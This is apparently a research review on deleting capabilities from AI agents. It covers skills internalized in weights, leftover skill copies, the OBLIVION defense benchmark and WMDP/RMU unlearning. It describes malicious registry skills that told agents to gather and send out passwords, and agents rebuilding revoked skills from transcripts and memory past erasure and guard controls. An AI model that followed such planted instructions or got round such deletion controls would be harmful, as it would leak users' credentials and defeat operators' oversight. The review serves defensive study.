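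Deleting a skill from an early version of a model could remove an ability that a later version would keep. In *SKILLC*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on paired attempts with and without skills, and gave extra credit for success without them. The gap between the two conditions was large at first and closed around the middle of training. It closed early for simple tasks, but was still narrowing between steps 50 and 150 for heating, cooling and two-object tasks.

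SKILL0 does not always improve a model more than ordinary training does. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, reran it on a newer 4-billion-parameter model. The model scored 81.0% on ALFWorld after the skills were removed, compared with 92.0% when it was trained with plain reinforcement learning. A high score after deletion shows that the ability is in the weights, but a comparison with a model that never had the skill is needed to show whether the skill contributed.

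### Models that cite a skill they no longer have

Liu, He and colleagues mainly studied a simpler kind of internalization. A model attempts tasks with a skill in its context, and the researchers keep the successful attempts. They remove the skill from the recorded prompts and fine-tune the same model on the edited attempts, so that it learns to act as if the skill were there. Before fine-tuning, the model completed 39.4% of ALFWorld tasks without the skill and 67.5% with it. After fine-tuning, it completed 83.9% without the skill.

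Some of that gain comes from practice on successful attempts of any kind, so a control compared two models, each trained on 773 successful attempts. The first model trained on successes achieved without the skill, so it never saw the skill or its results, and it reached 54.7%. The second trained on successes achieved with the skill, but with the skill removed from the prompts, and it reached 82.5%, which is 27.8 points higher.

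Internalization can also happen unintentionally. Liu, He and colleagues trained another model on the full set of skill-guided attempts and left the skill in the prompts, as a firm might if it fine-tuned an agent on its own work logs. When they later withheld the skill, the model still completed 76.3% of tasks. When they trained with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, it completed 51.8%. Fine-tuning on ordinary logs can therefore make later deletion of a skill much less effective, but how much less depends on the training method.

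The models fine-tuned with the skill removed also sometimes mentioned it. Across three benchmarks and two model sizes, between 12.2% and 46.0% of test trajectories (records of complete attempts) referred to guidance that was not in the model's context. One model, asked to examine a laptop under a lamp, began its reasoning with "According to the skills", although its context contained none. Such references appeared in at most 2.2% of trajectories from untrained models and from models trained with the skill left in the prompts.

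Those percentages include cases where a model only used the name of a strategy from the missing skill. If only explicit claims about absent instructions are counted, the range is 2.8% to 34.75%. A language model did the counting, but people checked a sample of 260 of its positive findings and agreed with 255.

After a deletion, such a reference could mislead an operator into searching for a leftover copy of the file when the text is coming from the weights. Checking the agent's full context would show whether the agent is still being given the file's text. The reference still suggests that the model trained on work done with the skill.

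The absence of references to a skill proves much less. Liu, He and colleagues used a detector to find the sentences that cited the skill and excluded them from the training loss. This cut the references by 72.5% to 94.6%, with no statistically significant change in task success. A model can therefore keep the ability but rarely mention the skill, so an operator who searches an agent's output for the deleted skill's name could easily miss that the ability remains.

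### What an operator needs to know before deleting

Deleting a skill file can't remove an ability the model has already learned in its weights, so the operator needs to know how the model was trained, including whether the skill was in the prompts during training and whether records of skill-guided work became training data. The operator also needs to know which version of the model is in use. A firm that rents a model from a supplier may not be able to get all of this information.

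Suppose the tax agent's supplier has fine-tuned it on several years of the firm's returns, and the firm then changes its rounding rule. Replacing the old skill file may not be enough, because the agent could keep applying the old rule from its weights. Liu, He and colleagues suggest that such conflicts could occur but did not measure them. If this happens, the firm would have to retrain the model or use an unlearning method.

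The experiments used models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and mostly tested household or shopping tasks. The skill files mostly contain general advice, such as where to look for an object, which a model could discover by trial and error. But a model could learn a firm's private rounding rule only if the training examples or rewards reflected it. The experiments don't establish how easily a large model absorbs such details into its weights, so the ALFWorld percentages are a poor guide to what a commercial agent would retain after a skill is deleted.

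## Rebuilding a deleted skill from leftover copies and records

Even if an agent's model never learned a skill in its weights, the agent can recover the skill after deletion if a copy or a detailed record stays within its reach. The standard command for removing a skill may leave such a copy. *chainctl skills uninstall*, a manual page from the software security company Chainguard, describes a command that deletes the skill only from the current project by default. If the user also has a global copy, the command leaves it in place and prints a warning, and the user must run the command again with the `--global` option to delete it. neokapi's manual page *kapi skills uninstall* describes a command that also removes only the project's copy by default.

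This default suits someone who wants to drop a skill from one project without breaking others, but not the accounting firm that wants its tax agent to stop using last year's procedure everywhere.

Chainguard's uninstall command also doesn't remove the skill from the registry, the online catalog from which people install skills. A second command, described in *chainctl skills delete*, removes published versions one at a time. Until someone has deleted every version, anyone with access can reinstall the skill, including an agent with permission to run chainctl.

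Deleting a skill's folder by hand may not remove the skill permanently either. According to *skills registry threat models* (2026), an essay on the security of skill distribution, programs that load skills commonly update them at launch. They read a lockfile, which lists the installed skills, and reinstall each entry. If the deleted skill is still listed, the next update could restore it.

### Skills withdrawn from a public registry

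Withdrawing a skill from a public registry stops new installations but doesn't remove the copies people already have. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August 2026 that the security firm Zenity Labs had found attackers publishing clones of existing skills on skills.sh, a registry owned by the cloud company Vercel. The clones were harmless at first. Once the clones had enough installs, the attackers added instructions for agents to gather passwords and access keys and send them out.

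Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity had identified, but Zenity warned that people who had already installed them would not be safe until they deleted their copies. One family of skills had more than 1.7 million installs, though Zenity couldn't say how many people the attack had affected. Installed copies can therefore outlast a skill's withdrawal, but the case doesn't show how many stayed in use.

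A withdrawn skill can also survive in an archive. In February 2026, OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* described this problem at ClawHub, the public registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw. When staff removed a malicious skill from the registry's database, it stayed in a public GitHub repository that was effectively a backup. Many people were copying the whole repository for their own use, so they received skills that ClawHub had already withdrawn.

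When Xiong and Zhang (2026) tried to refresh their data for *After the Party* in June, the repository was no longer accessible. They still had their copy from March and used it for their research. Anyone else who had copied the repository could also have kept the withdrawn skills.

Listings disappear from ClawHub fairly often. Xiong and Zhang recorded 65,175 listings on June 22, and 1,601 of them were missing on July 14. Owners may have deleted some of these, and moderators may have hidden others. According to OpenClaw's documentation, a hidden or revoked listing becomes unavailable on "public install surfaces", which don't include a copy already saved on someone's laptop.

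To recall a skill properly, a registry would need to know who had downloaded it and be able to notify them. It would also need agent programs that refuse to load versions the registry has marked as bad. *skills registry threat models* points out that many registries are just lists of links to code repositories, and that removing a link does not remove copies people have already made.

### Leftovers in the agent's own environment

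A firm that controls all its machines can at least search them for copies of the skill file. It also has to consider residual carriers, the leftover material from which an agent could rebuild the skill. For the tax agent, these might include:

- entries in the agent's memory, such as a note about the firm's rounding rule
- transcripts of earlier sessions, which may contain the skill's full text if the agent opened the file
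- cached files and helper scripts, including any that the agent wrote while following the skill
- tool schemas, which describe the inputs a tool accepts and could list every field in the firm's template
- registry records and drafts of the skill
- archives and backups of any of these.

Searching for the skill's name won't find all the leftover copies and records. A script that applies the rounding rule might not mention the skill, and an agent may have turned its work records into new skills with different names. In a 25-task test in *SkillJack*, a 2026 attack study, harmful skills that an agent had derived from earlier task records kept 80% of their effect after the researchers deleted those records.

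Some skills also set up processes that run without them. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, describes early malicious skills on ClawHub that created scheduled jobs on the user's computer. These jobs kept the attackers' connection open after the user removed the skill, so the agent didn't need to rebuild the skill for that part of its activity to continue.

### Erasing the leftovers and tracking what remains

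*OBLIVION* tests whether an agent can turn residual carriers back into a working skill, and whether a defense can prevent it. The study represents each attempt as a workflow:

w = (s, t₁, …, tₘ, k, e)

Here s is the residual carrier, t₁ to tₘ are the steps that transform its content, k is the sink, where the result ends up, and e is the effect a checking program can observe. If the tax agent rebuilt its old procedure from a transcript and saved it as a script, the transcript would be s, the saved file k, and the script's presence on disk e.

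In this study, an attempt counts as successful only if the checking program finds the effect. Reading the old transcript or explaining the old procedure isn't enough. The agent has to make the result persistent or callable, for example by saving a file, writing to long-term memory or registering a tool.

The defense has two parts. The first, Cross-Surface Coherent Erasure, coordinates deletion across six surfaces: the skill registry, the agent's memory, its files, its transcripts, its tool schemas and a placeholder for a gate on the agent's behavior. A separate adapter for each surface finds material connected with the skill and prepares to delete it or replace it with a marker. If any adapter fails at this stage, the coordinator cancels the other adapters' preparations. Otherwise, each adapter makes its changes and logs them.

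This procedure makes a firm less likely to clear the registry and forget the transcripts. But the log covers only the material that the adapters found, so a complete set of receipts doesn't prove that the deletion was complete.

The second part therefore monitors the agent as it works. It labels material from a revoked skill and keeps the label when the agent summarizes or rewrites it. The agent can still read old archives, since many harmless tasks require that. When labeled material is about to reach a sink that could make the skill usable again, the guard checks its rules and either blocks the step or flags it, recording the event but letting the step continue. The rules refer to kinds of operations, sources and sinks rather than particular file names, and the researchers fixed them before the final tests.

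The guard depends on the labels, so it could miss a carrier that nobody has identified as coming from the revoked skill. It would also have nothing to track if the model wrote an equivalent script from its own knowledge. The defense therefore works better for a private procedure than for an ability the model mostly has already.

### What the 11.4% figure counts

The main benchmark has 160 cases. In 88 of them, the agent attempts to rebuild a revoked skill. Another 8 resemble such attempts but are harmless, and 64 are ordinary tasks that test whether the agent remains useful. The researchers compared an agent with no defense, one with an earlier set of static rules, and one with the full system. The table converts the published block and flag rates into numbers of cases.

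| Defense | Successful rebuilding attempts | Cases blocked | Cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 of 88 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Static rules | 66 of 88 (75%) | 13 | 9 |
| Full system | 10 of 88 (11.4%) | 13 | 73 |

The full system blocked no more cases than the static rules. Nearly all of its large apparent improvement seems to come from counting flagged attempts as failures, even though a flag lets the step continue.

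The totals fit this explanation. Under the static rules, 22 attempts failed, which equals the 13 blocks plus the 9 flags. Under the full system, 78 attempts failed, but there were 86 blocks and flags. The difference of 8 equals the number of near-misses, so the system probably flagged all of those too. A separate test with 30 attacks and 10 harmless tasks is clearer evidence. The full system blocked nothing and flagged 24 cases, and the number of successful attacks fell by 24, from 30 to 6.

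Erasure is unlikely to explain these failures, because an agent with nothing left to rebuild from would not have reached a step that the guard could flag. If only the blocked attempts really failed, 75 of the 88 (about 85%) would have succeeded under either set of rules. *OBLIVION* warns that flags are not evidence of enforcement in a deployed system, but it presents 11.4% as the main result.

A firm could turn the flags into blocks, which should lower the success rate to roughly the published figure but would probably also block the eight near-misses. The study reports that the full system blocked no harmless cases, but that result depends on not counting flags as blocks. Flags on attacks, however, appear to count as protection.

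### What the benchmark leaves untested

The 100% success rate without a defense shows that rebuilding is possible, but doesn't measure how often it happens in real use. The researchers planted the carriers and specified beforehand a route from each one to a result. They used dummy data, and the harness only simulated registry changes, code execution and actions outside the workspace. A real agent's memory might contain only fragments of a skill, or its users might never give it a task that leads it to the old records.

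The study also included tests that made 1,904 calls to a live DeepSeek model. The model wrote a response or a plan of action, and fixed programs scored it. These tests capture some of the variety of real model output, but they don't cover an agent that has used a skill for months and accumulated its own records.

The most important missing test for comparing deletion with unlearning is erasure alone. One version of the system combined aggressive erasure with the guard, but none erased the carriers and then ran the agent without a guard, so the results don't show how much protection thorough deletion gives by itself.

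There is also no never-had reference, meaning an agent that had neither the skill nor the planted records. Such an agent might produce some of the same helper scripts from general knowledge, so it is unclear how many of the successes depended on the planted records. Rerunning each case without the skill or the records would answer this. It would also show the best result that deletion could achieve, since an ideal deletion would remove both.

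### The cost to harmless work

The full system passed all 64 ordinary tasks in the main benchmark. The researchers also wrote 128 harmless tasks that resemble the restoration of a skill, such as summarizing an archive, creating a helper script or moving a tool schema to a new format. On these tasks, the defenses did reduce the success rate:

| Defense | Harmless look-alike tasks passed |
|---|---|
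| None | 0.844 |
| Static rules | 0.750 |
| Full system | 0.742 |
| Aggressive erasure with the guard | 0.188 |

The full system passed about 13 fewer tasks than the agent with no defense. The static rules alone account for 12 of those, so the wider rules added very little to the loss. This may be because they mostly flag steps without stopping them. If a firm blocked the flagged steps, the loss could be larger.

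Aggressive erasure with the guard passed about 84 fewer tasks than no defense. It blocked 79.7% of the cases, so blocking probably caused more of the drop than missing records did. The experiment can't separate the two, but either way, a defense this strict would make the agent nearly useless for work involving old files.

The researchers' versions of three earlier defenses had similar trouble. Task Shield, which checks whether an action serves the user's goal, stopped every attack in the main benchmark but failed all 64 ordinary tasks. ClawGuard, which checks tool calls and registry changes, passed all the ordinary tasks but let 45.5% of the attacks succeed. StruQ, which separates trusted instructions from untrusted text, stopped no attacks. All three passed more of the look-alike tasks (78.5% to 81.3%) than the full system did.

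### The comparison with uninstalling an Android app

*OBLIVION* compares its problem to uninstalling a phone app. In *Life after App Uninstallation* (2016), Zhang, Ying and colleagues examined 122 system services in Android 5.0.1 and found 12 kinds of leftover data that an attacker could exploit. In one experiment, a malicious app took over email accounts because their login details had stayed on the phone after the user uninstalled the original mail app.

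When a user uninstalled an app, Android deleted the app's private folders, but shared services still held data they had stored for it. Android announced each uninstallation to these services but didn't require them to respond. The download service wasn't set up to receive the announcement. The print service received it but kept its records of failed print jobs. The user, the settings app and a system service jointly created some settings, and none of them was responsible for removing those settings.

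Agents have a similar division of responsibility. A skill's folder is easy to delete, but other programs may manage the agent's memory, transcripts and backups. An uninstall command that works only on local skill directories, like Chainguard's, won't clear those records.

Reusing the identifier of a deleted app or skill can cause trouble. Android gave each app a user number and could assign it to a different app after the first was removed and the phone restarted. Some skill registries release a deleted skill's name after a fixed period. If someone else then takes the name, a program that stores only the name could install the new skill in place of the old one. *skills registry threat models* notes that software package registries began permanently reserving deleted names after incidents of this kind.

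The comparison with uninstalling an app is weaker when it comes to rebuilding. A leftover transcript can contain the whole skill in a form that the model can follow at once, whereas a leftover password can give an attacker access to an account but doesn't bring back the mail app. An agent could also find and use the old procedure without an attacker, while looking for help with an ordinary task.

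### What complete deletion would require

Finding every leftover takes specialist work. Zhang and colleagues spent six person-months on their study of Android, including the experiments, and they had the source code and a fixed list of services. Whenever someone connects a new tool or copies a project, an operator's list of places to search changes. The operator also has to repeat the search after restoring a backup, because it may bring the skill back.

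Some of the leftovers have other uses. The tax agent's transcripts may be the firm's only record of why the agent prepared a return a certain way, and its memory may mix the old rounding rule with facts about clients. An agent that studied enough finished returns could probably work out the rule too, but the firm can't delete those returns just to make the agent forget the rule, and it may have a legal duty to keep them.

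Complete deletion is only worth the effort for some skills. A firm that is retiring an old tax format can delete the installed copies, remove the published versions and supply a new skill file that states the current rule. A few leftover transcripts would then do little harm. For a skill that steals passwords, the operator should also look for scheduled jobs and replace any credentials the skill could have read, because deleting the skill doesn't take back what it has already sent.

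## Unlearning hazardous knowledge and its effect on related subjects

A model trained on virology papers and hacking tutorials stores that knowledge in its weights, so developers have to use unlearning to remove it. Researchers have tested unlearning mostly on hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity. Current methods can lower a model's score on hazardous questions almost to chance, but they often also remove much of what the model knows about the most closely related legitimate subject.

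### A benchmark built from neighboring facts

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that researchers still use in 2026. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The test has 3,668 four-choice questions, with 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one.

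The benchmark is a proxy because publishing questions about building a weapon would spread dangerous information. The specialists instead wrote questions about precursors to the dangerous knowledge, its components and closely related topics, on the theory that losing these will also make a model lose most of what they lead to.

Li, Pan and colleagues could partly test this theory because they had withheld 122 biosecurity questions as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This supports the proxy as a measure of factual knowledge, but it doesn't show that the model had become less able to carry out a dangerous task, because the withheld questions were also multiple-choice.

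### How RMU scrambles a model's reading of the forget text

The same paper introduced an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). When a model processes text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU trains the model to produce unusable activations on hazardous text and normal ones on everything else:

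1. The developer collects forget text and retain text. For biology, the forget text was a set of research papers, including those behind the WMDP questions. For cybersecurity, it was passages from the code-sharing site GitHub that a language model had rated at least 9 out of 10 for offensive detail. The retain text was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles.
2. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model, picks one fairly early layer and draws a random direction, which stays fixed throughout.
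3. Training on the forget text pushes the activations at that layer toward a point far out along the random direction.
4. Training on the retain text holds the activations at that layer close to those of the frozen copy.

RMU uses the standard unlearning loss, with α as the weight on the retain part:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget = average over forget tokens t of ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over retain tokens t of ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖²

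M_updated(t) is the list of activations for token t at the chosen layer of the model being trained, and M_frozen(t) is the same list in the frozen copy. The random direction u has length 1, c sets how far along u the target lies, and ‖·‖² is the squared distance.

Suppose a layer had only two activations per token, with u = (0.6, 0.8). Li, Pan and colleagues used c = 6.5 and α = 1,200 for Zephyr, which puts the target at (3.9, 5.2). A forget token with activations (1.9, 3.2) is 2 below the target on each activation, so it adds 4 + 4 = 8 to the loss. A retain token with one activation that has drifted by 0.1 adds 1,200 × 0.01 = 12. Training therefore allows large changes on forget text but almost none on text that resembles the retain set.

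The method seems to work because later layers can't process the oversized activations. An earlier version, CUT, pushed activations toward a direction meant to represent a novice in the subject. Li, Pan and colleagues switched to a random direction after further tests showed that the size of the activations mattered but not their direction. They changed weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it, which reduces the computation needed. They acknowledge that this may obscure knowledge more than erase it. In their test, further training on the forget text brought the cybersecurity score back.

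### What the original experiment removed

Li, Pan and colleagues applied RMU to three models to make them unlearn biology and cybersecurity. They left out chemistry because they weren't sure that the safety benefit would outweigh the loss of useful knowledge. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 school, university and professional subjects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after unlearning. Guessing would score about 25%.

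| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biosecurity | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| WMDP chemistry (not a target) | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 55.2 → 54.7 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
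| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

RMU lowered average MMLU accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, but it reduced Zephyr and Yi to guessing on virology and lowered Yi's computer security score by 38 points. These are two of MMLU's 57 subjects, so a model can lose either one completely with hardly any effect on the average. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, which announced the earlier CUT version, described accuracy on general knowledge as "nearly untouched", and RMU's average supports a similar claim despite these losses.

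The MMLU questions are introductory, and Li, Pan and colleagues count the drop as a failure of precision, although some of it may look intended because WMDP includes 228 questions on dual-use virology. A model that had never seen the hazardous papers would presumably have learned basic virology from ordinary textbooks, so the unlearned models do worse than this never-had reference.

RMU was still much more precise than the older methods in the comparison. One of them, SSD, left Zephyr with a score of 50.2% on WMDP biosecurity, compared with 31.2% for RMU, and cut Zephyr's MMLU average to 40.7%.

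The damage to related subjects also depends on which subject is removed. In separate tests, Li, Pan and colleagues had Zephyr unlearn parts of MMLU itself. Removing economics cut the economics score from 60.2% to 27.3%, but the score in econometrics, a neighboring subject, fell only from 45.6% to 41.2%. Removing law cut the law score from 56.7% to 27.8%, and the jurisprudence score fell even more, from 71.3% to 37.0%.

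### Textbooks in place of expert-chosen data

Each new unlearning target needs its own forget set, which takes expert labor to assemble. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, had a language model write the forget set instead. GPT-4o-mini was given only the name of a field, such as "cybersecurity", and listed 10 subfields. For each subfield, it wrote 20 bullet points at each of four levels, from elementary school to PhD. It then expanded each bullet point into five short textbook chapters. The researchers split the 4,000 chapters into sentences and kept the 20,000 longest.

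They compared these textbooks with the WMDP forget sets on two models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, using RMU and two other methods. Representation Rerouting (RR) also shifts activations, and Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) works on the model's output probabilities. Each result is an average over the three best settings the researchers found. With the textbooks, the WMDP cybersecurity score fell from 41.5% to between 23.9% and 26.5% on Mistral, and from 46.8% to between 25.7% and 35.9% on Llama. The effect on MMLU's computer security questions varied far more:

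| Model and method | Computer security before | After, WMDP forget set | After, textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, RMU | 66.0% | 64.3% | 64.7% |
| Mistral, RR | 66.0% | 26.0% | 33.7% |
| Mistral, ELM | 66.0% | 43.0% | 27.0% |
| Llama 3, RMU | 77.0% | 25.0% | 29.3% |
| Llama 3, RR | 77.0% | 22.7% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3, ELM | 77.0% | 37.0% | 51.0% |

Only Mistral with RMU kept its knowledge of computer security, and it did so with either forget set. RMU reduced Llama's score on the subject almost to chance. Precise unlearning in one model is therefore poor evidence that the same method and data will be precise in another.

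Unlearning with the textbooks did less damage than unlearning with the WMDP set in five of the six cases, but the differences are often small. In the last row, the textbooks also removed less of the target knowledge, leaving a WMDP cybersecurity score of 35.9%, against 28.4% with the WMDP set. Scores fell less in computer science, which is less closely related to the target, than in computer security. With ELM and the textbooks, Mistral's college computer science score fell 9.7 points, from 50.0% to 40.3%, while its computer security score fell 39 points.

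In biosecurity, the textbooks were a weaker substitute for the expert set. RMU lowered Llama's WMDP biosecurity score from 71.0% to 49.2% with the textbooks and to 27.8% with the expert set. The comparison somewhat favors the expert set because it includes papers that the question writers used.

### Damage that multiple-choice tests miss

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues also tried CTFTime, a cybersecurity forget set that other researchers had scraped from the web with little filtering. Using it with RMU on Mistral lowered the WMDP cybersecurity score to 27.0%, while MMLU stayed at 59.7% and the computer security score barely changed, at 65.3%. By the original RMU experiment's measures, this would count as a very precise removal.

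However, the model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, fell from 50.2% to 4.5%, and Llama's fell from 75.3% to 1.8%. On a multiple-choice test, a model only has to rate the correct letter above three others, whereas on GSM8K it has to write out a multi-step solution and reach the right number. The unlearning apparently left the models' factual knowledge intact but ruined their ability to work through a problem.

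An agent that writes code or runs commands also has to produce long correct sequences, so the GSM8K result is more relevant to agents than the MMLU average. It's still only indirect evidence, because the experiment didn't involve agents. A developer using unlearning on an agent's model should test the agent on its ordinary tasks before and after.

Unlearning can also change how a model behaves on subjects that have nothing to do with the target. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, replaced RMU's random direction with one that stands for a concept. To find the direction for positive sentiment, for instance, they trained a simple classifier to tell positive from negative text by the model's activations. They then unlearned the WMDP subjects with the target

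M_frozen(t) + c·λ

where λ is the concept's direction. The activations on forget text thus keep their original content but gain a strong push toward the concept.

Before unlearning, Zephyr correctly labeled 82.5% of a set of negative movie reviews. After unlearning with the sentiment direction, it labeled 43.9% correctly and 44.9% as positive. Its average WMDP score was 26.5% and its MMLU score was 54.8%, close to the 25.4% and 55.8% it got with a random direction, so the change would not have been apparent from either score. Unlearning with a truthfulness direction raised its score on one version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 39.0% to 44.9%.

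Dang, Nguyen and colleagues produced these effects on purpose. When they used a random direction instead, the effects were much weaker, and Zephyr still labeled 77.1% of the negative reviews correctly. They also prove that when activations have many dimensions, a random direction is very unlikely to align with the direction for any given concept. For a layer with 4,096 activations, as in Zephyr, their bound gives at least a 98.8% chance that the cosine of the angle between the two directions is at most 0.05.

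The proof assumes that every direction is equally likely. Li, Pan and colleagues drew each entry of u from between 0 and 1, so any two directions overlap by about 0.75, and the guarantee doesn't strictly cover their original method. This probably matters little in practice, but a developer could remove the doubt by allowing negative entries.

### Why the boundary is hard to draw

Unlike a skill folder, an unlearning target has no clear boundary. The developer defines it only through examples, and the training has to generalize from them. Li, Pan and colleagues wanted this generalization because no one can list every dangerous fact. But if training on a paper about enhanced pathogens makes a model forget the content of similar papers, it can also make the model forget basic facts a student might ask about, such as how viruses replicate. They point out that with Wikitext as the retain set,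 RMU has no way to determine exactly where the forgetting should stop.

Related subjects also share internal representations in a model's weights. Some methods try to limit damage by changing only selected parameters, but Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) note in the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* that this assumes the target can be cleanly isolated, which is only approximately true in large models. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) argues that benchmarks like TOFU miss part of the difficulty. In TOFU, researchers teach a model about fictitious authors and then remove that knowledge, so it has had little chance to become entangled with the rest of what the model knows. Hazardous biology, by contrast, was part of the original training, mixed with ordinary biology.

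Even a perfect unlearning method can't separate the harmful and useful parts of dual-use knowledge. The search terms for the cybersecurity forget set included "network sniffing" and "dynamic analysis", which defenders also use. Li, Pan and colleagues suggest giving ordinary users the unlearned model and approved users, such as security professionals or virologists, the original. This avoids some of the harm from imprecise unlearning, but the developer then has to verify approved users and protect a model that still has the hazardous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues consider biology a better candidate for unlearning than cybersecurity because some biological knowledge, such as the history of weapons programs, has little defensive value.

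The WMDP score is also an imperfect measure of what a developer wants to remove. Li, Pan and colleagues say that a model with a high score may be unable to combine its knowledge into the steps of an attack, and that it may have memorized answers without understanding them. A lower score shows that the model picks fewer right answers, but not how much less it could help someone carry out an attack. An agent with tools might not need to recall the facts at all.

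### Whether better data would reduce the damage

Defenders of unlearning can reply that much of this damage comes from crude data, not the approach itself, and there is good evidence that the forget set matters. When Zhu, Zhang and colleagues used RMU to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter novels from Llama, using excerpts from the books as the forget set cut its score on a Harry Potter quiz from 75.6% to 36.8% and its GSM8K score from 75.3% to 20.6%. Using generated textbooks about the novels cut the quiz score further, to 26.2%, but left GSM8K at 73.3%.

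A similar contrast appeared in cybersecurity. With RR on Mistral, the WMDP forget set reduced the model's GSM8K score from 50.2% to 3.7%, while the textbooks reduced it only to 47.7%. With RMU on Llama, a forget set that GPT-4o-mini had filtered from general web text cut the model's MMLU average from 63.8% to 36.8% but left its WMDP cybersecurity score almost unchanged at 46.7%.

Variety may be part of what makes a forget set good. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues removed steps from their textbook pipeline, which made the text more repetitive, and scored each version by

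utility = ½ × (percentage fall on the target) + ½ × (average percentage change on general tests)

Variety doesn't always help. In biosecurity, utility fell from 17.8 with the full pipeline to between 12.7 and 14.2 with the reduced ones, but in cybersecurity it was about 17 with all of them.

Better forget sets have done less to protect the closest subjects. Unlearning with the textbooks still removed most of the models' knowledge of computer security in most of the combinations. One reason may be that the researchers chose their settings using a utility formula whose general tests are GSM8K, a trivia quiz and MMLU, so wiping out computer security barely lowers a setting's score. Adding the neighboring subjects to the formula would be an easy improvement.

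The evidence is weaker for the other half of the reply, which concerns the retain set. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues used Wikitext in every run. Li, Pan and colleagues assembled retain sets of general biology and computing text, but found that RMU worked better with Wikitext. According to them, retain text too similar to the forget text reteaches the model what it is supposed to lose. If so, the text that could best preserve the model's knowledge of virology is also the most likely to restore the hazardous knowledge.

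Those specialized retain sets also left out the subjects where performance fell most. The biology set excluded papers containing keywords from the biosecurity questions, and the search terms for the computing set covered databases, operating systems and web development but not security. A fair test would include introductory virology and defensive security in the retain set and measure the result with separate questions on both.

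Other researchers have changed the training method and kept the data. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses the WMDP forget sets and Wikitext, and reports lower WMDP scores and slightly higher MMLU accuracy than RMU on two models. But MMLU accuracy is averaged across subjects, and the original RMU results show that this average can rise or hold steady while accuracy on a single subject falls to the level of guessing.

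## Relearning after unlearning, and the cost of more durable removal

In the original RMU experiment, further training on the forget text brought the cybersecurity score back. Researchers call this relearning, and its speed is a measure of what unlearning left behind. Suppose a developer makes the tax agent's model unlearn tax work, then trains it on worked returns until it again completes 80% of them correctly. If this takes 1,000 returns, while a comparable model that never learned tax work needs 10,000, something useful must have stayed in the weights. The comparison gives a ratio:

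relearning ratio = training the never-had reference needs ÷ training the unlearned model needs

Here the ratio is 10. A ratio near 1 would suggest that the unlearning left nothing that makes the task easier to learn again.

The reference model has to match the unlearned model in everything except the target capability. A model that knows arithmetic and bookkeeping will learn tax work faster than an untrained network, even if it has never seen a tax return. Almost any unlearning would therefore look like a failure if the reference were an untrained network.

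Relearning can also reveal traces of a removed capability that don't appear in the model's outputs. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities in both languages, until the two agreed almost perfectly. Any test of outputs would have found almost no difference in their Korean ability. Yet when the researchers trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one improved much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, so the traces were in the bilingual model's original weights.

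### Chess models that lost a skill and models that never had it

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, made a more detailed comparison using chess. They trained language models on online games, with each move as one token. The target skill was responding to check, where a player's king is under attack and the next move must end the attack. Check occurs on about 7% of boards. A program can list every legal reply, so they could measure exactly how much of a model's probability fell on legal moves.

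The researchers trained the models that never had the skill of responding to check on the same chess games, but left every move made in check out of the training loss. Other models learned the skill normally, and the researchers then used unlearning on them, either by gradient ascent on those moves or by representation misdirection, which applies RMU's approach to the activations at those positions.

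For comparison, two more groups of models kept training for 8 million or 64 million tokens with the in-check moves left out of the loss, to test whether the skill would fade from disuse. The experiment covered 13 cases at four model sizes, from 9.7 million to 163 million parameters. The models in each case had similar prediction errors on other positions, so general chess ability doesn't explain the differences between them.

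Marosi and Antal then put the in-check moves back into training and counted the tokens each model needed before it assigned 60% of its probability to legal replies. Some models that had lost the skill started with higher scores than a model that never had it, so they counted the latter's tokens only from the point where it reached the same score. From there, a model that never had the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens as one that had lost it, depending on how the skill had been lost.

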